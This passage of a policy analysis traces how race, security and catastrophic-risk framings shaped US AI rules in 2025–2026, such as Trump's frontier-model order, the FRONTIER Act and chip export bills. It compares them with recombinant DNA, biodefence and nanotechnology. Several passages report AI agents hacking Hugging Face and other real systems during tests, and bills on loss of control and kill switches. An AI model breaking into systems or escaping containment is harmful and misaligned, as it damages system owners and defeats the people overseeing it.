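Race framing also doesn't protect domestic companies from every burden, because export controls are themselves harsh regulation. Violators can go to prison for 20 years, and Nvidia expected the April 2025 limits on the H20 to cost it $5.5 billion. The fines in SB 53 are minor by comparison. But export controls govern who may buy a product. They don't require a developer to test a model before Americans use it or to compensate anyone it harms, so they are compatible with Abiri's argument, which is mainly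 about domestic safety oversight.

China's proposed controls also apply to exports rather than to safety at home. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft from October 2026 that would cover 23 AI technologies. The draft would limit companies' deployment of restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use the models through websites and apps. Technology already released as open source would be exempt. The commerce ministry said one aim of the draft was to prevent misuse, so it also draws on the threat strand.

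### Preemption as a test

Race framing and near-term harm framing conflict directly over a federal ban on state AI laws, because the ban's supporters want to free developers from rules that states have often passed to protect residents. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that without this pause, the United States might lose the AI race to China.

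Cruz led the Senate effort against state rules, citing competition with China. He had used the stories of individual victims to pass the TAKE IT DOWN Act. He seems to have picked the framing that suited each bill.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some child safety laws. She then abandoned it, saying that Congress shouldn't block states from protecting their citizens before it had passed protections of its own. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

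That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he had clearly lost. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general also disliked the ban because it took power from the states. The vote shows that framing AI as a race wasn't enough to override state law, but child safety was only one of the reasons the ban failed. Another attempt to pass it, through the annual defence bill, failed later that year.

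In December 2025 President Trump turned to an executive order, which created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to explore withholding broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. The order also asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override state rules but leave state child safety laws alone. That exemption applied only to the proposal, so child safety laws had no firm protection against a lawsuit.

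In the same order, the White House criticized Colorado's discrimination law but made room for laws against harm to children. Both are near-term harms with real victims, so framing a risk as near-term can't explain the difference. Republicans' hostility to diversity policies and the broad appeal of protecting children explain it better.

States' behaviour after the order is harder to interpret. Brennen counted 109 new state AI laws by 1 July 2026, down from 121 by the same date in 2025, and the number of states passing any fell from 39 to 29, though some legislatures were still in session. If the threat to broadband money had deterred states, those with the most to lose should have passed fewer laws. Whether they did depends on how California, which hadn't yet acted, is counted. States with new AI laws had an average of $742 million in broadband funding, compared with $921 million for those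 without, but moving California into the first group reversed the pattern.

The subjects of the laws shifted toward child safety and data centres, both of which the White House order had exempted. Brennen thinks the exemptions may have encouraged the shift, but expects both subjects would have attracted attention anyway. States enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots and similar products, eight of them in states under full Republican control. Most of the more than 100 chatbot bills that legislators had introduced had not become law by July, despite the exemption and a sympathetic victim.

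## The United States in 2026: one year of federal decisions followed step by step

While states kept passing AI laws, the federal government spent much of 2026 arguing about frontier models. Between April and December, the president and Congress heard AI described as a hacking threat, a possible cause of human extinction and a technology to keep from China. The same president and Congress were in office throughout, so their decisions are easier to compare than those of different countries or decades. But events and the approaching midterm elections also affected what politicians were willing to do.

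### An order Trump wouldn't sign

In April, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, the model whose apparent hacking ability worried members at the House roundtable that month. The White House spent weeks discussing how to handle such models, according to The Daily Signal's *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*, and officials drafted an executive order that used the threat strand of security framing. Its aim, as quoted in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, was to "strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure". Under the draft, developers could have voluntarily given the government access to new models up to 90 days before their wider release.

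President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with AI executives expected at the ceremony, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand. CyberScoop reports that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order and worried that it could harm American companies in their competition with countries like China. He also mentioned the jobs AI was creating, and The Daily Signal quotes him as saying he thought the order "could have been a blocker".

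Threat framing had brought the order as far as a signing ceremony when Trump stopped it, citing the AI race and innovation. Officials wanted to see new models early because they worried about attacks, but Trump saw this as a delay that put the US lead at risk.

Trump may have had other reasons. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, names three prominent opponents of the draft: Elon Musk of SpaceX and Tesla, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser. OpenAI reportedly supported it. The three opponents reportedly spoke to Trump before he put the order on hold (The Washington Times, 2026). The argument about China may have persuaded him, or he may have acted because influential businessmen objected and used China as a convenient public explanation.

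### From 90 days to 30

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. The table compares it with the draft.

| Feature | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation by developers | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access to a new model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
| What the access period comes before | Wider release | Release to "trusted partners" |
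| Others who could get early access | Cybersecurity testers in critical infrastructure | Trusted partners that the developer and the government choose together |

Journalists disagreed about how much had changed. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* describes the earlier version as stricter. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) calls the two nearly identical. The basic scheme survived but the main number fell by two thirds, so both descriptions are defensible.

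The real reduction may be smaller than that. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes the clause on early access, which gives the government up to 30 days before a developer releases the model to trusted partners. Press accounts of the May draft counted its 90 days back from the wider release instead. If the partners had the model to themselves for another month under the revised order, for example, the public would get it about 60 days after the government did.

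The May draft already made participation voluntary, so opponents did not win that concession between the two versions. Axios reports that some people involved wanted a mandatory scheme and that Sacks secured agreement to keep it voluntary, along with the shorter period. He and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, also pushed for language to prevent mandatory licensing. The final order states that its section on frontier models does not authorize any compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

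According to *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, Trump approved the order on the evening of 1 June because he felt that enough of the industry accepted a 30-day period. The second version asked less of developers and had more of their support. This explains why he signed it after rejecting the May version better than framing does, because the diagnosis was much the same in both.

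Most of the order's firm instructions apply to federal agencies. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, set out the main ones:

- The Pentagon and the committee responsible for national security systems had 30 days to prioritize cyber defence.
- The Treasury had 30 days to form a clearinghouse in which companies and infrastructure operators could volunteer to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
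- Several agencies had 60 days to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models the early access scheme covered.
- The attorney general was to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The order also directed the budget office to check whether any existing grant programmes had money for AI tools that detect software flaws, but this instruction did not appropriate any new funds.

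A developer that stayed out of the scheme would face no penalty under the order, but Levi and colleagues warn that it might find government contracts harder to win, which could make participation less voluntary in practice. They also point out that President Biden obtained voluntary commitments from developers in 2023 to test their systems before release. Companies could decline testing under both presidents, but Trump's order concentrated on cybersecurity, while Biden's commitments covered safety as well as security.

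Even the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with innovation framing, crediting American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists the order's aims as stronger cybersecurity, protection of infrastructure and continued leadership. Security framing brought the subject to the president's attention, but he approved a measure that he could also describe as good for the industry.

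### A bill on catastrophic risk before the alarm

Members of Congress were working on a law about catastrophic risk before public alarm peaked in September. On 23 July, Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had sponsored the bill on CAISI, introduced the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its first cosponsors. They took it from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

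The bill would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing risk, undergo independent audits, report serious incidents and keep assessing whether their models could cause a catastrophe. Smaller frontier developers would have lighter duties. The state frontier laws, especially the one in Illinois, take a similar approach.

Obernolte combined three framings to describe his bill. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that it would protect Americans from "catastrophic risk", avoid undermining innovation and keep the United States the global leader in AI. This combination makes sense for a Republican who needs votes from colleagues worried about China, but it is then hard to attribute any support for the bill to the catastrophic risk framing alone.

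In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, tried to add containment requirements to the FRONTIER Act. Containment means keeping a model inside the system where its developer runs it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) links his proposal to the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He also wanted a committee to debate and amend the bill in September. The hack appears to have changed what at least one legislator proposed, which most of the alarming speeches at the April roundtable did not do.

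### The September alarm

In early September, current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that the companies' products could threaten human existence. By then, models from both companies had broken into real systems during tests. The employees framed the risk as catastrophic, while the break-ins could be used to support either that framing or a security one.

Trump rejected the catastrophic diagnosis and answered it with race and innovation framing. He called the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity a "hoax" in a social media post on 14 September, linked in Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. He also claimed that China's leader, Xi Jinping, would do nothing to stand in AI's way, and predicted that AI and data centres would bring more economic development than oil or the internet.

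Trump also argued that the government already had enough power. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) quotes him as claiming "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". In his June order, he had told prosecutors to pursue people who used AI for hacking, but he had also ruled out compulsory approval of new models under the order's testing scheme.

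The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that companies could regulate themselves. He opposed a moratorium on AI development because "we will lose our edge to China". The leading bipartisan bills, however, would have required audits, tests or a means of shutting a model down, not a moratorium. By arguing against a moratorium, Johnson could cite competition with China without explaining why an audit would make the United States fall behind.

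Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, disagreed with Trump and objected to the word "hoax". His view of the problem was closer to that of the people issuing warnings, but his preferred response was closer to Johnson's. He wanted the industry to start by working out its own rules, some of which Congress could then write into law.

### Three bills and little time

Three bipartisan measures received particular attention in September. Roll Call describes their main provisions.

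| Sponsors | Main requirement | Department responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Obernolte and Trahan | Large developers publish safety frameworks covering catastrophic risk | Commerce |
| Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal | The government sets up a programme to test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control | Energy |
| Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran | Powerful frontier models have a "kill switch", and the government can order shutdowns | Homeland Security |

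All three proposals already existed when the employees issued their warnings. Solender writes that these "doomsday warnings" revived existing proposals. In Kingdon's terms, the proposals were solutions waiting for a policy window. Catastrophic framing helped them get attention in September but didn't create them.

Moran's part in the third bill was a change from 2025, when he agreed with a witness's warning at the China committee's hearing but proposed nothing. He now had a specific response to loss of control, and it was stricter than most of those in Congress. His case shows that a legislator can speak about a risk without proposing anything and later sponsor a bill, but it doesn't show that the warning caused him to sponsor this one.

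Senators Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote. Their bill covers loss of control, but in the part of the letter that Solender quotes, they appealed to security. They warned of "rogue AI agent swarms" that had hacked public websites and could "wreak havoc on our cyber infrastructure". They were citing a past event and a threat that the White House had officially recognized in June, which may have seemed more persuasive than a forecast of extinction.

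The choice of department affects who can see the results of oversight. Under the June order, the NSA's director uses a classified test to decide which models count as dangerous. Trahan said her bill would instead put AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it". Security framing may get a government to test models sooner, but it can also make the findings secret, so voters, customers and outside researchers can't check them.

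The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, probably including at least parts of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. In December 2025, Trump had ordered officials to challenge state AI laws, so the override might attract Republicans who would otherwise oppose the bill. According to Roll Call, it made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and Democrats. The bill's net effect on regulation would depend on whether its federal duties were stricter than the state duties they replaced.

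Republican leaders did not make time for any of the three. Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess that lasted until after the midterm elections. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, did not expect a bill to be ready for a vote. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working on a separate bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but doubted that it would gain support. Several senators told Roll Call that Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch on 15 September, during the alarm.

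Opponents also blocked a bill for an AI Safety Board. Trump and AI executives signed a voluntary accord, but regulators cannot enforce it. Obernolte and Trahan's bill was revised in November, and another proposal, the SAFE AI Act, was at the outline stage. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

### Why the order moved faster than the bills

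After AI was framed as a security risk, the president issued an order within about two months of Anthropic's announcement. Framing AI as a catastrophic risk was followed by letters, renewed interest in bills and a voluntary accord. Neither framing appears to have led to a binding federal duty on developers of frontier models by early December.

The two cases differ in the kind of decision involved as well as in framing, so they don't show that security framing works faster. An executive order needs only the president's signature, while most bills need 60 votes just to get through the Senate. If Congress had tried to write the June order into law, it might have taken as long as the FRONTIER Act. And if Trump had believed the September warnings, he could have issued another order in days.

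His beliefs therefore matter a great deal. In June he accepted that advanced models created new security problems, but in September he denied that they could destroy humanity. Framing could explain the difference, since he may find hackers easier to imagine than a loss of control. But he was also facing different demands, because the June order let companies decline, while the September bills would have placed legal duties on them or given the government power over their models.

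Trump accepted a voluntary measure both times, much as Governor Newsom signed the milder SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047. Two decisions by one president are a small sample, though, and nobody ran the better test of offering him a strict measure under security framing and a mild one under catastrophic framing.

The seriousness of events alone doesn't explain the difference. By September, models had broken into real systems, whereas the April alarm was mostly about what Mythos might be able to do, yet the government did not do more in September. But by the middle of that month, the elections were only seven weeks away and the House was about to leave Washington. The June order may also have reduced the pressure for a law, because Trump's supporters could point to an existing testing scheme. Hawley said that he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally and that his bill would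 "put a little more process around it".

Security framing might still lead to rules for AI developers through defence contracts. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that in October a bipartisan group of senators proposed that the Pentagon create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance. These requirements would be weaker than a general law because a company could avoid them by not selling to the Pentagon. But they would apply to models already in use, and the department could enforce them as a customer without Congress having to decide how to regulate the whole industry.

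### Chip controls in the defence bill

Congress came much closer to passing strict rules on selling AI chips to China. By 4 December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence authorization bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg reporting.

The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell models to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it also addresses Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including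 machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. It would give allied countries 150 days to align their own controls.

Supporters used both strands of security framing. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at a hearing called "Protecting America's AI Advantage", a title that suggests a race. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, opened by saying that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Huang of putting national security at risk for profit and asked why the government had let him.

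At the hearing, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that his company had complied with the law. Senators also asked about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore. American intelligence officials reportedly suspect her of connections to Chinese intelligence, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. As a focusing event, the hearing fit a security framing unusually well because it involved a named company, a rival state and suspected links to Chinese intelligence.

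The scandal can't be the whole explanation, because the three bills were already advancing. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a 15 July report reproduced by Senator Banks's office, said that the Senate's defence bill would include all three. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already approved versions of each with substantial bipartisan support. In September, Senate Democrats were pressing Trump over his dealings with Xi as the two leaders met, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). The hearing may have helped remove the last obstacle. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott had not publicly supported the bills until that day, and Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval they needed.

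A similar bill, the Gain AI Act, had failed in 2025 under much the same framing, when Nvidia, with support from the White House, successfully lobbied to remove it from the defence bill. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million opposing him and now claimed to be in favour. Concern about China was not new in 2026, so something else must have changed the bills' prospects. One possible cause is the smuggling, and another is that Nvidia had less to lose, since it had stopped selling its licensed H200 chips to China and had told investors to expect no revenue from the country. It still earned $2.4 billion there in the previous quarter from less advanced chips.

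The bills also had a reliable vehicle in the defence authorization bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. A member who dislikes one attached measure has to weigh it against pay, equipment and everything else in the package. The FRONTIER Act had no such vehicle in September. Defence bills are a natural place for measures on China, so security framing can help a proposal get into a bill that is likely to pass anyway. This effect depends on congressional procedure as much as on persuasion.

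Negotiators still softened the rules by replacing a ban on servicing restricted chipmaking tools in China with a requirement that companies such as ASML get American permission first. China accounts for about a fifth of ASML's expected revenue this year, so a ban would have been expensive for an important ally's largest technology company.

Congress had not released the final text of the defence bill by 4 December, and both chambers still had to pass it. If Trump signs it with the chip measures included, security framing will have accompanied a strict AI-related statute in 2026. The statute would mainly regulate companies that make or export chips and chipmaking tools, rather than developers of frontier models.

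## Earlier technologies: recombinant DNA, biodefence, nanotechnology and genetically modified crops

The federal decisions of 2026 are too recent for anyone to know which will last. Arguments about the risks of four older technologies have had decades to affect rules and budgets, so they give a better idea of how long a framing's influence can last.

### Recombinant DNA as a laboratory hazard

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and splice it into another, making recombinant DNA. They often used *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut, and some feared that they might create a microbe that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. The catastrophic framing therefore came from people doing the research. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) quotes the microbiologist Robert Pollack, who described work with possible cancer viruses as a "pre-Hiroshima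 condition". Donald Fredrickson directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of this research, from 1975 to 1981, so his account includes his own role.

In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that could give bacteria new toxins or new antibiotic resistance, and experiments that spliced in DNA from animal viruses. The following February about 150 people, nearly all of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the experiments.

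The organizers of the Asilomar meeting kept the agenda narrow. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, told participants that discussing hazards was more important than discussing benefits. The organizers also left out biological weapons, saying that a 1972 treaty already covered them. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organizers knew many participants were worried about weapons but expected the subject to cause an alarmist overreaction.

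The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *Spineless Again*, argues that NIH had already decided to develop voluntary safety controls and that the conference was meant to support that decision. In her account, questions about military, industrial and medical uses would have interfered with that purpose. The group Science for the People sent an open letter asking for public participation and a longer pause, but the conference never formally discussed it.

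Narrowing the subject to safety probably made agreement possible at the 1975 Asilomar conference. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) is an account by one of the four participants who weren't scientists. He brought many of the original leaders back 25 years later, along with historians, officials and ethicists, and the consensus was that the conference had succeeded only because it was limited to safety.

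Fear of outside control also helped the scientists agree. On the last evening, lawyers told them that they could face lawsuits and that government would insist on a say. Fredrickson writes that this made them more determined to show they could finish what they had started. The next day they voted to resume work with safeguards, and only four or five people opposed the final statement.

The omissions mattered later. Cobb (2025) reports in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that the Soviet Union had recently begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its Asilomar delegation were involved. A debate in California probably wouldn't have stopped them. Cobb also reports that Berg had learned a few weeks before the meeting that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought to patent a key technique. He thinks that if others had known,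 they would have seen self-regulation as a way for scientists to get rich.

### The 1976 guidelines and the bills that failed

An NIH advisory committee adopted the conference's statement as interim rules the day after the meeting ended. Fredrickson issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* describes the guidelines' four levels of containment, which ranged from simple laboratories for harmless organisms to laboratories with airlocks and protective clothing for dangerous pathogens. The guidelines weren't law, but scientists who ignored them could lose their NIH funding. Fredrickson preferred guidelines partly because NIH could revise them quickly as the science changed.

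Meanwhile, the public had heard a more frightening version of the story. According to Time's *Doomsday*, newspapers that had paid little attention to the research began printing scare headlines after Asilomar. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat from Massachusetts, held his first hearings two months later. In Cambridge, home to Harvard University, Mayor Alfred Vellucci warned that "something could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". Even so, the city council voted in February 1977 to let the research resume under rules that were, in Time's view, only slightly stricter than NIH's.

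Members of Congress introduced at least twelve bills on recombinant DNA between 1976 and 1979, but Congress passed none of them. Fredrickson's staff drafted the first, mainly to override local rules for a limited period. Kennedy's was much stricter. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a federal commission would have licensed laboratories, sent inspectors and fined scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation.

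One reason was that the evidence had changed. At a 1977 conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous gut pathogen. Sullivan noted in *Legislative the Laboratories*, a news report from the time, that some of the scientists who first raised the alarm now believed the research was safe and were working hard to remove the toughest parts of Kennedy's bill.

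Universities had interests of their own. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* reports that Harvard lobbied for a federal law that would override local rules, then withdrew its support for a House bill by Paul Rogers after an amendment weakened the override provision. Harley Staggers, another House Democrat, asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Wright's chapter "Derailing Legislation", in her book *Molecular Politics*, discusses biomedical research as an "affected industry", much like any other business facing regulation.

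Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) says that the legislation died in a House committee partly because the committee's chair was on bad terms with the chair of the subcommittee handling the bill. Their conflict could have hurt the bill under any framing.

Still, the narrow framing probably made it easier for opponents to end the debate. Experiments showing that a microbe can't survive outside the laboratory are a good answer to the worry that it might escape, but they would not have satisfied someone worried about weapons or about who would own the technology. NIH relaxed its rules on *E. coli* experiments in January 1979, and revised versions of the guidelines still apply today.

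### Biodefence before and after the anthrax letters

Biological weapons, which the Asilomar organizers had left off the agenda, later attracted far more public money than laboratory safety. In autumn 2001, soon after the 11 September attacks, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organizations and senators. The letters infected 22 people and killed 5, according to *Emerging Infectious Diseases*, a review of research at one of NIH's institutes.

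The table shows two counts of federal spending on civilian biodefence. The first is from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Federal Funding for Biological Weapons Prevention and Defense*, with Department of Defense spending subtracted. The second, from Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013), is higher because it includes defence programmes with civilian uses.

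| Fiscal year | Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, without Defense | Sell and Watson |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $0.59 billion | |
| 2002 | $3.92 billion | |
| 2003 | $4.55 billion | |
| 2004 | $5.96 billion | |
| 2005 | $8.17 billion | |
| 2001 to 2005 together | $23.20 billion | $24.37 billion |
| 2006 | $5.04 billion | $5.84 billion |
| 2007 | $4.82 billion (estimate) | $5.49 billion |
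| 2008 | $5.08 billion (request) | $5.46 billion |
| 2009 | | $8.18 billion |
| 2010 | | $5.65 billion |
| 2011 | | $5.73 billion |
| 2012 | | $5.56 billion |
| 2013 | | $5.86 billion (estimate) |
| 2014 | | $6.69 billion (request) |

The 2001 figure is a poor baseline because it includes $175 million for the Postal Service, almost certainly emergency money that the government released because of the letters. Excluding the Postal Service, spending rose from $418 million in 2001 to $3.34 billion in 2002, an eightfold increase in one year. The peaks in 2005 and 2009 come from Project BioShield, a programme to buy vaccines and drugs, which received its money in large advance payments. Apart from those peaks, annual spending stayed at roughly $5 billion to $6.5 billion for a decade.

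The White House (2004) counted only health and homeland security programmes and still reported that biodefence funding rose from $294 million in 2001 to $5.2 billion in 2004. Funding for NIH's biodefence research grew from $53 million to $1.6 billion over the same period, which the White House described as the largest increase for any initiative in NIH's history.

Most of the money went on preparing for an attack. Programmes to stop states and terrorists from getting biological weapons received $874 million between 2001 and 2008, under 2 per cent of the total including defence. Their share in 2001 was 3 per cent. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security* describes how officials began to call drugs and vaccines "medical countermeasures", which made it easier to treat buying them as part of security policy. Seeing the problem as one of security could equally have supported more inspections and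 diplomacy, so it doesn't by itself explain this choice of response.

The biodefence label also covered much ordinary public health work. Sell and Watson found that 88 per cent of the 2014 request was for programmes that also had other goals, such as preparing hospitals for disasters and basic research on infectious disease. Some of this work may therefore have been funded because it was framed as security, when it would have struggled to get money on its own merits. Some of the growth in biodefence funding may also be existing work under a new name.

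Many microbiologists thought the new money had distorted their field, and in 2005 more than 750 of them signed an open letter to NIH's director. By their count, NIH's infectious disease institute had awarded 33 grants mentioning priority bioweapons agents from 1996 to 2000 and 497 since then. Grants for other disease-causing microbes fell from 627 to 457. This resembles the trade-off in the distraction hypothesis, except that here the threat of an attack was drawing researchers away from common diseases. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, replied that biodefence research would also help against natural infections. Some researchers had probably also started mentioning anthrax in their applications to improve their chances of funding.

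NIH's budget would have grown a good deal without the anthrax letters, because the government was already doubling it over the five years from 1998 (Agres, *Bioterrorism Projects Boost US Research Budget*). President George W. Bush requested another $3.7 billion for 2003, about 40 per cent of it for bioterrorism. NIH's proposed bioterrorism budget for that year was $1.748 billion, up from $274 million, according to CIDRAP's *Proposed 2003 HHS budget includes a 45% boost in bioterrorism-related spending*. Without the letters, some of that money might have gone to cancer or heart disease. But most biodefence spending was outside NIH, so the doubling can't explain why it rose overall.

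The attacks themselves are the stronger rival explanation. Politicians didn't need much persuasion to see anthrax in the post as a security threat, and a different description might not have reduced the spending by much. Framing is more useful for explaining why the funding continued after the shock had passed. Watson and Watson (2017), in *Funding and Organization of US Federal Health Security Programs*, note that Presidents Bush and Obama and both parties in Congress supported these programmes. But by then, the programmes' laboratories, staff and suppliers also wanted them to continue.

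### The same research as an accident risk

The biodefence programme added laboratories where an accident could happen. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted about $1.9 billion for building or improving high-containment laboratories, including at least 20 new ones. It also warned that knowledge gained for defence could help someone make a weapon.

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Experiments like these, which give a pathogen new abilities, are known as gain-of-function research. The federal advisory board on biosecurity first treated the work as a security problem and asked journals to leave out details terrorists could use. A few months later it supported publication of revised papers. The researchers voluntarily paused such experiments for about a year, but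 the government kept the option of funding them.

Laboratory accidents in 2014 changed the discussion. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, and one of the agency's laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on NIH's campus. In October the White House, citing recent safety incidents, stopped new funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the viruses that cause SARS and MERS. It asked scientists with existing grants to stop voluntarily. NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department introduced a special review for proposals to make dangerous pathogens more transmissible or deadly.

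Fear of an attack had led the government to fund research on pathogens and then to worry about who could read the results, but the government stopped funding some of the experiments for fear of an accident. Few historical cases come closer to showing the same activity under two framings. However, the accident framing affected funding only once there were events to support it. Critics had been warning about accidents since at least 2012, and the government paused funding only after accidents happened in its own laboratories.

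The pause was also small compared with the biodefence budget. It initially affected about 20 projects, roughly half of which later received exemptions. Concern about accidents returned after the Covid-19 pandemic, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until they had a new policy.

### Nanotechnology and self-replicating machines

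Nanotechnology means making and using materials and devices at the scale of billionths of a metre. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler imagined tiny machines that could assemble objects atom by atom. He warned that machines able to copy themselves might get out of control and consume the living world, which became known as the "grey goo" scenario. In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, repeated the warning in *Wired* magazine and argued that scientists should give up some kinds of research.

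President Clinton had announced a large national research programme a few months earlier and framed it in terms of innovation. Congress gave the programme a legal basis in the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), whose aims included American leadership, productivity and industrial competitiveness. The Congressional Record shows the Senate majority leader, Bill Frist, asking to take up the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objector can block. Senators evidently didn't see grey goo as a reason to delay the funding.

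Catastrophic framing entered the statute only as a subject for study, in provisions that did not restrict research. Congress ordered a review of whether standards or guidelines were needed for the responsible development of nanotechnology, including self-replicating machines and their release into the environment. It also wanted researchers to consider the possible use of nanotechnology in "developing artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity".

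The act authorized about $3.68 billion for five agencies over four years.

| Agency | Authorized, 2005 to 2008 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $1,734.0 million | 47.1% |
| Department of Energy | $1,459.0 million | 39.7% |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | $307.2 million | 8.4% |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration | $153.9 million | 4.2% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $24.8 million | 0.7% |

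The Environmental Protection Agency's 0.7 per cent understates the total spent on safety, because other agencies also studied it. In 2006 federal agencies reported spending about $38 million on research into health and environmental risks, a little under 3 per cent of a $1.35 billion programme. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in 2008 that this figure was too high, because about 18 per cent of the money had gone to projects that weren't mainly about risk.

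According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative*, authorizations under the act expired in 2008, but many of its other provisions had no end date. Congress continued to appropriate more than $1 billion a year for the research without a current authorization.

Self-replicating machines gradually dropped out of the policy debate. The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's assemblers were physically impossible. Drexler disagreed, but in 2004 he and a colleague wrote that useful nanotechnology wouldn't need self-replicating machines, which removed much of the reason to build them.

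By 2004, companies were putting nanoparticles into sunscreens, clothing and food, and toxicologists wanted to know what the particles did inside the body. That year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a report for the government that gave this question much more weight than grey goo. The academies recommended that regulators treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance, because nanoparticles can behave differently from larger particles of the same material.

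European rules later followed a similar approach. The EU has required cosmetics companies to mark nanomaterials in their ingredient lists since 2013, and companies registering chemicals to supply specific information on nanoscale forms since 2020. In 2022 it banned titanium dioxide as a food additive because its food safety authority could not rule out damage to DNA. Part of the concern was that the powder contained nanoparticles.

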